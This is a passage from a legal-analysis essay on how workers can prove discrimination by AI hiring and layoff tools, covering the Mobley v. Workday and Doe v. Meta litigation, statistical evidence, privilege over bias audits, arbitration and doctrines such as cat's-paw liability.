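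Workday also objected that its customers use different features and that any effect would vary between them. Lin held that a single policy can have a provable overall effect even if some parts of a company, or in this case some employers, show none. That is reasonable as a rule about who can sue together, but pooling employers can mislead a statistician. The gap in the example could arise without any age bias:

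| Applicants | Employer A advances 20% of everyone | Employer B advances 5% of everyone | Total advanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 younger | 667 apply, 133 advance | 333 apply, 17 advance | 150 |
| 1,000 over 40 | 333 apply, 67 advance | 667 apply, 33 advance | 100 |

Both employers treat the two groups identically. The older applicants do worse only because more of them applied to the employer that rejects nearly everyone. The significance test cannot detect this because it only rules out chance. An expert should therefore compare people who applied for the same job and then combine the results. She should compare the software's labels as well as the rejections, because a recruiter, rather than the software, may have caused a gap in rejections.

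Workday raised a similar objection about applicants who were not qualified. Lin answered that qualifications are not part of the initial disparate impact case, unlike in a claim of intentional discrimination. But Lin accepted that qualifications might make the statistics harder to prove later.

Even if the plaintiffs' comparison were sound, Workday could defend itself by proving that the gap came from a reasonable factor other than age. Matching skills to a job posting sounds like such a factor, but Workday would need evidence that the software really does that. The plaintiffs can therefore begin a disparate impact case without explaining the software's decisions, but Workday may have to explain them to defend itself.

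### Which of the 900?

In the first example, the system rejected 900 older applicants. If older applicants had advanced at the younger group's rate of 15% and nothing else had changed, 50 of those 900 would have advanced, but the figures don't show which 50. A rejected applicant picked at random would have about a 5.6% chance (50/900) of being one of them, far below the "more likely than not" standard of a civil trial.

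The practice could therefore be unlawful even if almost none of the people it rejected could show that they lost anything because of it. Lin's order partly deals with this by separating the remedies. Someone who wants the court to stop the practice only has to show that it denied her an equal chance to compete and that she intends to apply again. She does not have to prove she would have got the job. Lin suggested that a trial could first address whether Workday broke the law and whether to stop the practice, and then each person's damages.

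At that second stage, individual evidence is needed again. As with Nina's medical leave, an expert could remove the clues to an applicant's age, rerun her file, and see whether her rating changes from "low" to "good". But if she applied in 2020, the version of the algorithm that scored her may no longer exist.

### The rulings of March and June 2026

On 6 March 2026 Lin decided whether the age statute lets job applicants, as opposed to employees, sue over disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts, the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits, have held that it does not. According to HR Dive (2026), Workday argued that Congress had tried and failed to extend the statute to applicants, and that an earlier Californian decision in applicants' favour had lost its force because the Supreme Court has since told judges not to defer automatically to federal agencies. Lin replied that the earlier decision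 did not depend on such deference. She added that judges may still find an agency's view persuasive, and that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces these laws, had long held that the statute covers applicants.

In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, Heather Bussing sums up the order as "not much, carry on". She is right that it contains no finding about Workday's software, because on a motion to dismiss the court decides only whether a claim could succeed if the allegations were true. But the order's legal ruling matters more than she suggests, because the age collective consists entirely of applicants and depends on it. In July Judge Lin refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. A higher court could still side with the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits years from now, after both sides have paid for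 the statistical evidence.

Lin did dismiss some claims in March, but allowed the plaintiffs to try again. One came from Jill Hughes, a cancer survivor with asthma, who had not explained how software could discriminate against her because of those conditions. Bussing doubted that it could detect them. The new complaint said that gaps in employment, medical leave and patterns typical of treatment could act as proxies for illness, much as Nina's logged hours did for her leave.

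On 22 June Lin let that claim continue, but the win was narrow. A lawyer on Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* points out that Workday had argued only that Hughes lacked permission to add the new allegations, not that they were too weak.

The same ruling strengthened the case against suppliers under California law. In March, Lin had found too little connection between the claims and the state. The plaintiffs then alleged that Workday designs its tools and carries out the screening from its California headquarters, and she accepted this as enough, even for people who live and applied elsewhere. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, explain that she relied on *Raines*, a 2023 California Supreme Court decision that makes an agent directly liable for what it does on an employer's behalf. The plaintiffs therefore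 do not have to prove first that an employer broke the law. The plaintiffs also argued that Workday was liable as an employer for using the same tools to hire its own staff, but Lin struck out that theory because she had not given them permission to add it.

### Workday's own bias tests

Workday has tested its software for bias, and the plaintiffs asked for the data, code and results. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler, who handles disputes over evidence in the case, denied their request on 29 May 2026 because attorney-client privilege protected all three. This privilege keeps communications between a client and a lawyer confidential when they are made to seek or give legal advice.

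The plaintiffs argued that the privilege covers communications, not facts, and that data scientists' code is not a communication with a lawyer. They said that assigning an attorney to a datafile doesn't make technical work privileged. They also said Workday had given up any privilege by advertising its bias testing in an "AI Fact Sheet", by failing to keep its audit data from 2023 and 2024, and by showing some test data to an outside auditor.

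According to the defence firm Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, Beeler accepted that raw data is not privileged. But Workday's lawyers had chosen which data to test in order to give legal advice, and those choices could reveal their thinking. Workday had also not sent the results to a regulator. Beeler held that mentioning in a fact sheet that the tests existed was not the same as relying on them in court. Lin upheld the decision on 24 June, calling it "well-reasoned".

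A good argument for this result is that a company may decide not to test if it expects the results to become evidence against it, and then nobody finds the problem. The privilege also restricts Workday, which will probably have to disclose its own tests if it tells jurors that they found no bias. In an ordinary case, the other side loses little because it can run its own analysis on the same raw data.

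That last point is much weaker here because of Beeler's other main ruling that day. The plaintiffs had asked for applicant data from Workday's customers. Parties to a lawsuit must hand over documents in their "possession, custody, or control", and she held that Workday did not control this data because it had no legal right to obtain it on demand. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) quotes the contract, under which the customer "owns all right, title and interest" in its content. The plaintiffs pointed to a clause that let Workday release data under a court order, but Beeler did not think the clause gave Workday control.

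So the plaintiffs could not see Workday's tests or get the data from Workday to repeat them. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, reports that some subpoenaed customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday. Beeler encouraged everyone to cooperate.

The ruling may also change how companies test. Houston Harbaugh calls it a roadmap and advises clients to have lawyers choose the data from the first day. The lawyer Phil Favro gives similar advice in *AI Governance* and adds that companies should restrict who sees the results. If that becomes routine, engineers who could fix a biased feature may never learn about it, which would defeat the best reason for having the privilege. A supplier could also keep telling customers that it tests for bias while nobody outside the company could learn what the tests found.

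The privilege ruling is defensible by itself, but a judge who keeps a company's tests secret should make sure the other side can run its own. Mandatory audits are another way to address this secrecy. New York City requires employers that use certain hiring tools to publish a summary of a yearly independent audit, which compares selection rates by race and sex but not age.

### What the plaintiffs have left

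Beeler ordered Workday to produce its EEO-1 reports, which count its employees by job category, race and sex, and its filings with the agency that oversees federal contractors. Workday uses its tools on its own applicants, so these documents may show what it knew about disparities. But EEO-1 reports don't record age, and they leave out applicants who were turned away.

The plaintiffs can also seek evidence from Workday's customers. *Mobley v. Workday Is a Warning About Opaque AI, Not AI Itself* (Flanagan, 2026) reports that a court ordered Workday to hand over a list of every company that uses its AI hiring tools. With that list, the plaintiffs know whom to subpoena, though each subpoena may lead to another dispute about cost and confidentiality.

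The records may not include age. In 2025 Lin suggested estimating it from graduation years. Estimates will put some people in the wrong group, which tends to make a real gap look smaller. If a fifth of each group in the example were misplaced, the rates would appear to be 11% and 14% instead of 10% and 15%, and the ratio would rise from 0.67 to 0.79, just under the four-fifths threshold.

Workday is using these gaps in its defence. On 10 November 2026 it asked Lin to break up the age collective and to refuse the plaintiffs' separate request for class actions over race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI ever scored most of the 15,000 people who joined. It also says the plaintiffs' expert declined to give an opinion on causation and did not analyse age, because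 the data the plaintiffs had obtained did not include it.

If that description is accurate, the age claim is in serious trouble, because the plaintiffs must first prove a significant disparity. Part of the difficulty comes from the ruling on customer data. Workday had confirmed in 2025 that it could look up an applicant's Candidate Skills Match score if the customer agreed. But the plaintiffs' lawyers may also be partly to blame. In a January order (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Lin wrote that Workday's evidence strongly suggested they had been "asleep at the wheel" over discovery for seven months. The lawyers said they were still waiting for the bias audits.

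Workday also argues from the plaintiffs' own statements, which describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not. The statements therefore can't prove what the software did, but they also can't rule out that it had an effect, because a list of rejections gives neither rejection rates nor outcomes for younger applicants.

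With better data, dividing employers the same way could give the plaintiffs their strongest evidence. Suppose older applicants trailed younger ones by 5 percentage points at employers that used the feature and by 1 point at similar employers that didn't. The extra 4 points would suggest that the feature was responsible, without anyone having to explain how it works. Employers that switch on such features may differ in other ways from those that don't, so it would be even better to compare one employer's figures from before and after it switched the feature on.

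Lin will hear both of Workday's challenges on 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the collective, its members would have to sue individually (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*). Few could afford a statistician, and one person's applications would provide too little data to show a disparity.

### Suing without federal help

President Trump's order of 23 April 2025 against disparate impact enforcement did not apply to private suits like Mobley's, and Lin certified the collective three weeks later. Fisher Phillips' *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action* predicted that the order would almost certainly reduce government enforcement. That September the EEOC told its staff to close pending complaints based on disparate impact. Workers must still complain to the agency first, but they can sue once it closes the file.

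The federal EEOC at first backed Mobley against Workday's attempt to dismiss the case, citing its own guidance on hiring algorithms, which it later deleted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit* reports that AARP, which represents older Americans, has since filed legal arguments supporting the plaintiffs. AARP has no power to collect evidence.

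The EEOC power that private plaintiffs will probably miss most is its ability to investigate an employer and demand its records before anyone files a lawsuit. The agency could have asked Workday's customers for the applicant data that the plaintiffs have struggled to get. Without such an investigation, workers have to find lawyers willing to pay for years of discovery before they know whether there is a disparity.

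The retreat could also weaken the argument that the age statute protects applicants. Lin found the EEOC's support for that reading persuasive partly because the agency had held it for so long. If the EEOC now reverses its position, judges elsewhere may find it easier to side with the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits.

Since October 2026, Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims, Mills reports. Workers there still have to prove discrimination. California's requirement that employers keep data from automated decisions for four years may be more useful to a plaintiff like Mobley, because statistical evidence of discrimination depends on applicants' records.

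## Meta's 2026 layoffs: proving that a score led to a dismissal

In *Doe v. Meta Platforms*, filed in July 2026, twenty-six employees allege that Meta used internal AI tools to choose people for layoffs, and that the tools penalised anyone who had taken medical or family leave. Meta says people made all the decisions. The case appears to be the first against a major American company over the use of AI in layoffs, according to Carrier Management (2026). When they sued, the employees had less information than the applicants suing Workday, who at least know that employers buy its software to sort applications.

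### What the workers allege

Meta announced in April 2026 that it would cut about 8,000 jobs, roughly a tenth of its workforce, and began the layoffs on 20 May. Twenty-six employees sued anonymously. According to Carlton Fields' *Lawsuit Challenges Meta's Use of Artificial Intelligence to Make Layoff Decisions*, each had taken or sought protected leave, or asked for a disability accommodation, in the previous two years. They were still formally employed at the time, because Meta planned to start ending their jobs on 22 July.

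The workers allege that Meta used a "constellation" of AI systems to score and rank people. They deny that "managers who knew the work" drew up the list, in a passage of the complaint quoted in Ars Technica's *Lawsuit claims Meta's layoff decisions were made by AI, not humans* (2026). *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims* (Sellers, 2026) lists the main systems. Metamate is an assistant built on a large language model, and "second brain" agents learn from an employee's own messages and documents. Dashboards count the tokens (small pieces of text) that each person's AI use consumes. A productivity score allegedly draws on keystrokes, mouse activity, screen content and browser history. The workers also say that AI tools helped with performance reviews.

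Someone on leave types nothing and uses no tokens, so the workers argue that such a person "by design" cannot build up many of these scores (Ortutay and Olson, 2026, *26 Meta employees sue, alleging AI-driven layoff picks hit workers*). They say Meta made no allowance for this. Nina's claim rests on the same theory, with logged hours as the proxy for leave.

The individual accounts fit this theory to different degrees. Outlook Business' *H-1B Employees Sue Meta, Cite Deportation Risk After AI-Driven Layoffs* mentions an engineer whose ratings fell after leave for an injury, which fits well. It also mentions a manager whom Meta laid off two weeks into a medical leave. Two weeks would hardly lower a score that covered several months, so the timing may reflect a human motive or coincidence. Ortutay and Olson report that another man says his manager warned him that taking leave would get him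 selected for layoff. He may not need to prove anything about software if he can prove that his manager said this.

The 26 workers' cases alone cannot show that the layoffs fell more heavily on people who took leave. All 26 had leave or accommodations because the lawsuit is about such workers. If 12% of Meta's staff had taken protected leave in those two years, about 960 of the 8,000 people laid off would have taken it even if Meta had chosen them at random. The workers need the actual figures, which Meta has.

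They bring 21 claims, including disparate impact and violations of the Family and Medical Leave Act. They also say Meta broke new rules in California and New York City by failing to test its systems for bias, according to FBC News. The New York claim looks weak because the city's audit law covers hiring and promotion but not layoffs. California's rules make evidence of testing, or the lack of it, relevant to a discrimination claim, though they do not strictly require a test.

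### Meta's sworn answer

Meta answered with a sworn statement from Linh Doan, a director in its human resources department. Doan said business leaders had chosen whom to lay off using documented, neutral criteria. Sellers lists these as job level, past performance ratings, tenure, location, job function, specialised skills and the efficiency of reporting structures. Doan also said AI had made none of the selection decisions, and that Meta had not selected any of the plaintiffs because of leave or disability.

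This broad denial leaves some gaps. If a leader read a score and then made the decision herself, it would still be true that AI did not make it. Doan's list includes past performance ratings, which the workers say AI tools influenced. Meta has denied considering people's use of AI in performance reviews, but the workers' allegations also cover keystrokes and other activity data.

Doan may also know which criteria the company gave its leaders without knowing how each leader chose. If one leader pasted her team's reviews into an AI assistant and asked who contributed least, Doan could honestly describe the official process and still be wrong about that team.

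### "Not in the rooms where it happened"

The workers asked Judge William Orrick for a temporary restraining order to keep them in their jobs while they pursued their claims in private arbitration. He refused on 17 July. He found that they had raised "serious questions going to the merits" but had not shown they were likely to win.

The workers' main problem, Orrick said, was that "they were not in the rooms where it happened". According to Wiessner's *Meta employees' lawsuit shows that if AI fires you*, Orrick thought he had to take Meta at its word because the workers had no evidence to rebut its account. That is a reasonable way to decide an emergency request, since the side that wants the order has to justify it. But the same objection would defeat almost any worker, because hardly any attend the meeting where managers decide to dismiss them.

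Orrick wrote that discovery, the exchange of evidence before a hearing, would be "necessary to test the credibility of Meta's declarants" (Black, 2026, *'Wave of the Future'*). He did not find that Meta's account was true.

He also had to decide whether the workers faced harm that no later award could repair. They listed five kinds, and he held that money or similar relief could make up for four of them, including lost health insurance and unvested shares. The fifth was harm to immigration status. Four of the workers had visas that Meta sponsored and would have up to 60 days to find a new sponsor, change status or leave the country. According to Manatt's *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination*, Orrick thought this harm was probably irreparable, and he ordered Meta to explain in a sworn statement by 23 July how and why it had selected those four workers.

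The order required Meta to commit within days to an explanation for choosing each of four people, before their lawyers had seen its files. This may be the most valuable part of the order for proof, because a list of seven criteria does not show why Meta chose a particular engineer. If emails or spreadsheets later contradict an explanation, the contradiction will be evidence of pretext. The order did not require explanations for the other 22.

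The workers had also asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have lasted longer. Orrick said he might grant it if they found evidence of "whether and how AI was used in an improper manner". Their lawyers publicly asked current and former Meta employees to come forward. Meta argued on 10 August that the individual arbitrations could provide all the relief the workers wanted, according to MLex's *Meta opposes injunction for laid-off employees* (2026).

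At a hearing on 24 August, Orrick said the record still did not persuade him that the workers were likely to succeed. *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration* (Miller, 2026) reports that he thought their claims probably belonged in arbitration, where they could ask for an independent audit of the layoffs. These remarks concerned a likely outcome, and news coverage up to early December 2026 does not appear to include a written ruling on the injunction.

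### What arbitration does to proof

In arbitration, a private decision-maker hears the dispute instead of a judge and jury. Meta's employees had agreed to arbitration as a condition of their jobs, as most American workers now do. Their agreements still let them ask a court for a temporary order, and without that exception there might be no public record of this dispute.

Each worker has to bring a separate, confidential case. Christine Webber, a workers' lawyer who is not involved, told Wiessner that even someone who proved a system discriminated "left and right" would have "no way of sharing that information with other employees". If Nina obtained her company's selection spreadsheet in arbitration, she might not be able to show it to a colleague listed in it. The colleague would have to request it again, and a different arbitrator might refuse. The Meta workers are better placed because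 they share lawyers, who will know after the first case what to request in the second, even if they can't reuse the documents.

Evidence about groups is the hardest to obtain in arbitration. To find out whether people on leave fared worse, an expert needs records of thousands of employees, and an arbitrator deciding one person's claim may consider a request for them excessive. The employment lawyer Brian Markovitz also told Black that arbitrators tend to favour companies that appear before them repeatedly, and that even good rulings for the Meta workers would not have "much precedential effect".

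Meta's argument still has some force. An arbitrator can hear witnesses under oath and order a company to produce documents or give a worker her job back, so a worker with one strong claim and a good lawyer might do as well in arbitration as in court. Arbitration isn't completely secret either, because California requires arbitration providers to publish who won each case and how much they were awarded, though not the evidence. And the Supreme Court held in *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002) that a worker's arbitration agreement does not bind the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. The agency could investigate Meta and sue it in open court, though it has largely given up disparate impact cases.

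### From leave to a place on the list

Whoever hears the case, a worker who blames a score for her dismissal has to prove that a system scored her, that a protected fact lowered the score, that the score reached the decision-maker, and that it changed the outcome.

The existence of a score can be hard to prove. The best evidence is the stored output, or a log showing that the system processed the worker's data. The employer may answer that the tool had another purpose, for example that a token dashboard only tracked computing costs. With an assistant like Metamate, there may be no permanent score, because it would rank people only if someone asked it to. The worker then needs the log of what managers typed, since an official inventory of the company's scoring systems would not include individual prompts.

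To show that leave lowered her score, Nina needs the saved inputs, her leave dates and the system's rule for absences. Suppose she normally sends an AI assistant 40 requests a week and takes 13 weeks' leave in a 26-week period. Her total is 520, while a colleague who worked at the same pace throughout has 1,040. Leave has halved her figure if the dashboard ranks people by total, but has no effect if it ranks them by requests per week worked, since both then have 40. A single line of documentation could show which measure the dashboard uses. If it doesn't, an expert can recalculate her score without the leave. The company may also say that Nina's scores were poor before her leave, which her earlier scores would confirm or refute.

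An employer might accept the arithmetic but argue that a measure of work done is neutral. The law firm Holland & Hart's *When 'Neutral' AI Metrics Aren't* advises companies to ask what such metrics measure, and notes that nothing has yet been proved in the Meta lawsuit. In *Pagel v. TIN Inc.* (2012), which concerned a salesman who had taken medical leave, a federal appeals court held that an employer need not lower its standards for the time an employee is at work, but may have to adjust them so that protected absences don't count against him. A half-year target that ignores three months' leave would be hard to defend under that rule.

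The employee must next show that the score reached the decision-maker. Access logs can show who opened a dashboard and when. Messages between managers and human resources staff may mention scores, and the employee's lawyer can question managers about what they read. Earlier versions of the selection list are especially useful, because someone may have deleted a column of scores before circulating the final one. The company may say that nobody looked at the scores, or that its lawyers prepared the list and privilege protects it. Even if a judge accepts the claim of privilege, as one did for Workday's bias tests, managers generally still have to answer questions about which facts they knew.

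A score can lead to a dismissal even if the manager never saw it. If software picked 600 names and managers chose 400 of them without seeing any scores, the software still determined who was at risk. A score could also lower a performance rating months before anyone planned a layoff, and the manager might then truthfully testify that he looked only at ratings.

Workers aged 40 and over can sometimes get a useful document without suing. When an employer asks a group of laid-off workers to give up age discrimination claims in return for severance pay, federal law generally requires it to disclose the job titles and ages of the people it selected and of comparable people it kept. It must also state the "eligibility factors", which some courts have interpreted to include the selection criteria. The document won't mention leave or scores, but a company that listed one set of criteria in May and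 testifies to another in November will have to explain the difference.

### 392 out of 400

The last thing to prove is that the score changed the outcome. Suppose a company lays off 400 of its 4,000 staff. It has a scoring system with a cut-off of 50, but says that managers ignored the scores and chose whom to lay off based on the quality of their work.

| Score | Staff | Dismissed | Share dismissed |
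|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50 | 400 | 392 | 98% |
| 50 or above | 3,600 | 8 | 0.2% |

If scores had nothing to do with the layoffs, the company would have dismissed about 40 of the 400 low scorers, so chance cannot explain why it dismissed 392. But the company could still argue that managers independently chose nearly the same people because the scores and their own judgments both reflected poor work.

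An expert could test whether the scores led to the dismissals by comparing people just below and just above the cut-off. Suppose 40 people scored 48 or 49 and the company dismissed 39 of them, while 60 people scored 50 or 51 and it dismissed two. The two groups probably did similar work, so managers who had not used the scores would be very unlikely to divide them at the same point.

She could also examine the criterion the company says it used. Suppose that was a rating each manager gave independently of the software, and that the 4,000 staff divide like this:

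| Manager's rating | Dismissed, score below 50 | Dismissed, score 50 or above |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 297 of 300 (99%) | 5 of 100 (5%) |
| Satisfactory or better | 95 of 100 (95%) | 3 of 3,500 (0.1%) |

The company kept 95 of the 100 people who had low ratings and good scores, and dismissed 95 of the 100 who had decent ratings and bad scores. These figures are very hard to reconcile with its account. The comparison works only because ratings and scores did not always match. If everyone with a low rating had also scored below 50, and everyone else above it, the expert could not tell which one had led to the dismissals.

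Even so, the company can argue that it would have dismissed Nina anyway, because the 98% describes 400 people and she is only one of them. Suppose it closed a product and dismissed all 34 people who worked on it, 30 with low scores and four with high ones. If Nina was among them, her score made no difference, however closely managers followed the scores elsewhere. Or her manager might testify that he would have dismissed her for her seven customer complaints alone. Nina would then look for other people he managed who had seven complaints and a score above 50. If there were three, his testimony would be hard to believe if he kept them all, but much more credible if he dismissed two.

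The figures also don't show how her leave affected her score. She has to prove separately that without it she would have scored 54, as she would under the balanced formula. Once she has done that, the table helps her again, because the company dismissed only one in 450 people who scored 50 or more. It therefore needs a good reason to think it would have dismissed her anyway.

The type of claim determines who has to prove what would have happened. Some of the Meta workers say they were laid off during medical leave. In such cases, federal regulations require the employer to show that it would have laid the worker off even without the leave.

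### Giving the score as the reason

The company could instead admit using the scores and say that it dismissed Nina because hers was low. *Burdine* requires a reason specific enough for her to rebut, and a federal appeals court enforced this requirement in *Figueroa v. Pompeo* (2019). The State Department had refused to promote a Foreign Service officer and said that its selection boards had ranked other candidates higher under written criteria. The court held that this explanation was not enough without evidence of how the boards had applied the criteria to him.

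By that reasoning, "46, and the cut-off was 50" is too vague. Even a judge who would accept a uniform cut-off as specific might reject this one, because the company kept eight people who scored below 50. The stricter approach makes more sense, because an employee who knows only the cut-off can check whether others were treated the same but not whether her own score was right.

If the company gives the score as its reason, it also concedes that the score existed, reached the manager and decided the matter. Nina then has to prove only that her leave lowered the score. An employer therefore has a strong incentive to say that people made the decision. But it must then give a reason for each employee's dismissal, and under *Figueroa*, general criteria like those Doan listed would probably not be enough.

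### Can software be the monkey?

American lawyers speak of "cat's-paw" liability when a biased person gets an unbiased manager to dismiss someone. The name comes from a fable in which a monkey persuades a cat to pull chestnuts out of a fire. The cat burns its paw and the monkey eats the nuts.

The leading case is *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011). Vincent Staub was a hospital technician and an army reservist, and his two supervisors resented the time he spent on military duty. One gave him a disciplinary warning for breaking a rule that he said did not exist. The other later reported that Staub had ignored the warning, which he denied. A vice president of human resources, whom Staub did not accuse of hostility to the military, reviewed Staub's file and fired him.

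The Supreme Court unanimously held that the hospital could be liable. For an employer to be liable, a supervisor must act out of the forbidden bias and intend to cause an adverse employment action, and the act must be a proximate cause of the dismissal, meaning the connection is not too remote. The vice president's review did not automatically protect the hospital. A biased report can remain a cause if the reviewer takes it into account without establishing that the dismissal was justified apart from it. A manager who opens Nina's file, sees "46" at the top and reads the rest in that light has arguably done the same with the score.

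Some of the Court's reasoning supports treating software as the biased source. The justices worried that an employer could escape liability by giving the final decision to someone who knew nothing of the bias and relied on supervisors' reports. An employer could do this even more easily if that person relied on a score instead. The employer also chose the software, which follows instructions more exactly than any supervisor would. For Nina, it hardly matters whether the manager's distorted picture of her came from a colleague or a dashboard.

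The case against applying *Staub* to software is stronger, because *Staub* requires a motive and an intention, and software has neither. The Court also relied on the principle that a supervisor acts as the employer's agent, which doesn't obviously extend to a program. If a harmful effect were enough, almost every disparate impact claim would become a claim of intentional discrimination and carry the larger damages that Congress reserved for those claims.

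A person's bias can still affect a decision made through software. Suppose a supervisor resents Nina's leave and enters a false rating to get rid of her. The system combines it with other data into a score of 46, and a vice president who has never met her signs the dismissal. The supervisor has done what Staub's supervisors did, and the added calculation should not change the result. Nina would have to prove that he entered the rating because of her leave and that it lowered her score below the cut-off. Her claim is weaker if he gave the rating long before anyone planned layoffs, because he may not have intended or expected it to lead to her dismissal. It is weaker still if a model learned a pattern from thousands of old ratings by dozens of supervisors, none of whom was thinking about Nina.

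### Honest belief in a faulty score

If nobody at the company wished Nina harm and the manager simply trusted a score that a software bug had lowered, her discrimination claim would probably fail in the many American courts that protect an honestly mistaken employer. This rule makes some sense, because discrimination law punishes bad motives and the manager didn't have one.

Some courts require more than sincerity. In *Smith v. Chrysler Corp.* (1998), the Sixth Circuit, which covers four states including Michigan and Ohio, required an employer to show that it reasonably relied on "particularized facts" it had at the time. A manager who read Nina's complaints before dismissing her could meet that test even if some of them turned out to be false. A manager who saw only her score of 46 had no particular facts about her, so his sincere trust in the dashboard should not be enough. This is the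 better rule for scores, because if sincerity were enough, a company would be safer when its managers knew as little as possible about how the system worked.

The defence also needs a person who held the belief. If software selected everyone who scored below 50 for dismissal and a manager approved the list without reading it, it is hard to say what the manager honestly believed about any of them.

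An employer's honest belief is a defence only to claims that depend on motive. It does not defeat a disparate impact claim, where the employer has to justify the practice itself, and it may not defeat a medical leave claim either. In *Bachelder v. America West Airlines* (2001), an airline fired a woman partly for absences that it wrongly thought the leave act did not protect. The Ninth Circuit, whose decisions bind Orrick, held that she only had to prove that protected leave was a negative factor in the decision, and that the airline's intent was irrelevant. A Meta worker who can show that leave lowered her score and that the score counted against her may therefore win under the leave act without proving that anyone was biased or that the software was a cat's paw.

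For other claims, the manager's knowledge matters, and a worker can sometimes add to it. If Nina learns of her score before the dismissal is final, she should tell the manager in writing that she was on medical leave for four of the thirteen weeks. He may then check the score and correct it. If he dismisses her without checking, he will find it much harder to testify that he honestly believed her score of 46 reflected her work.
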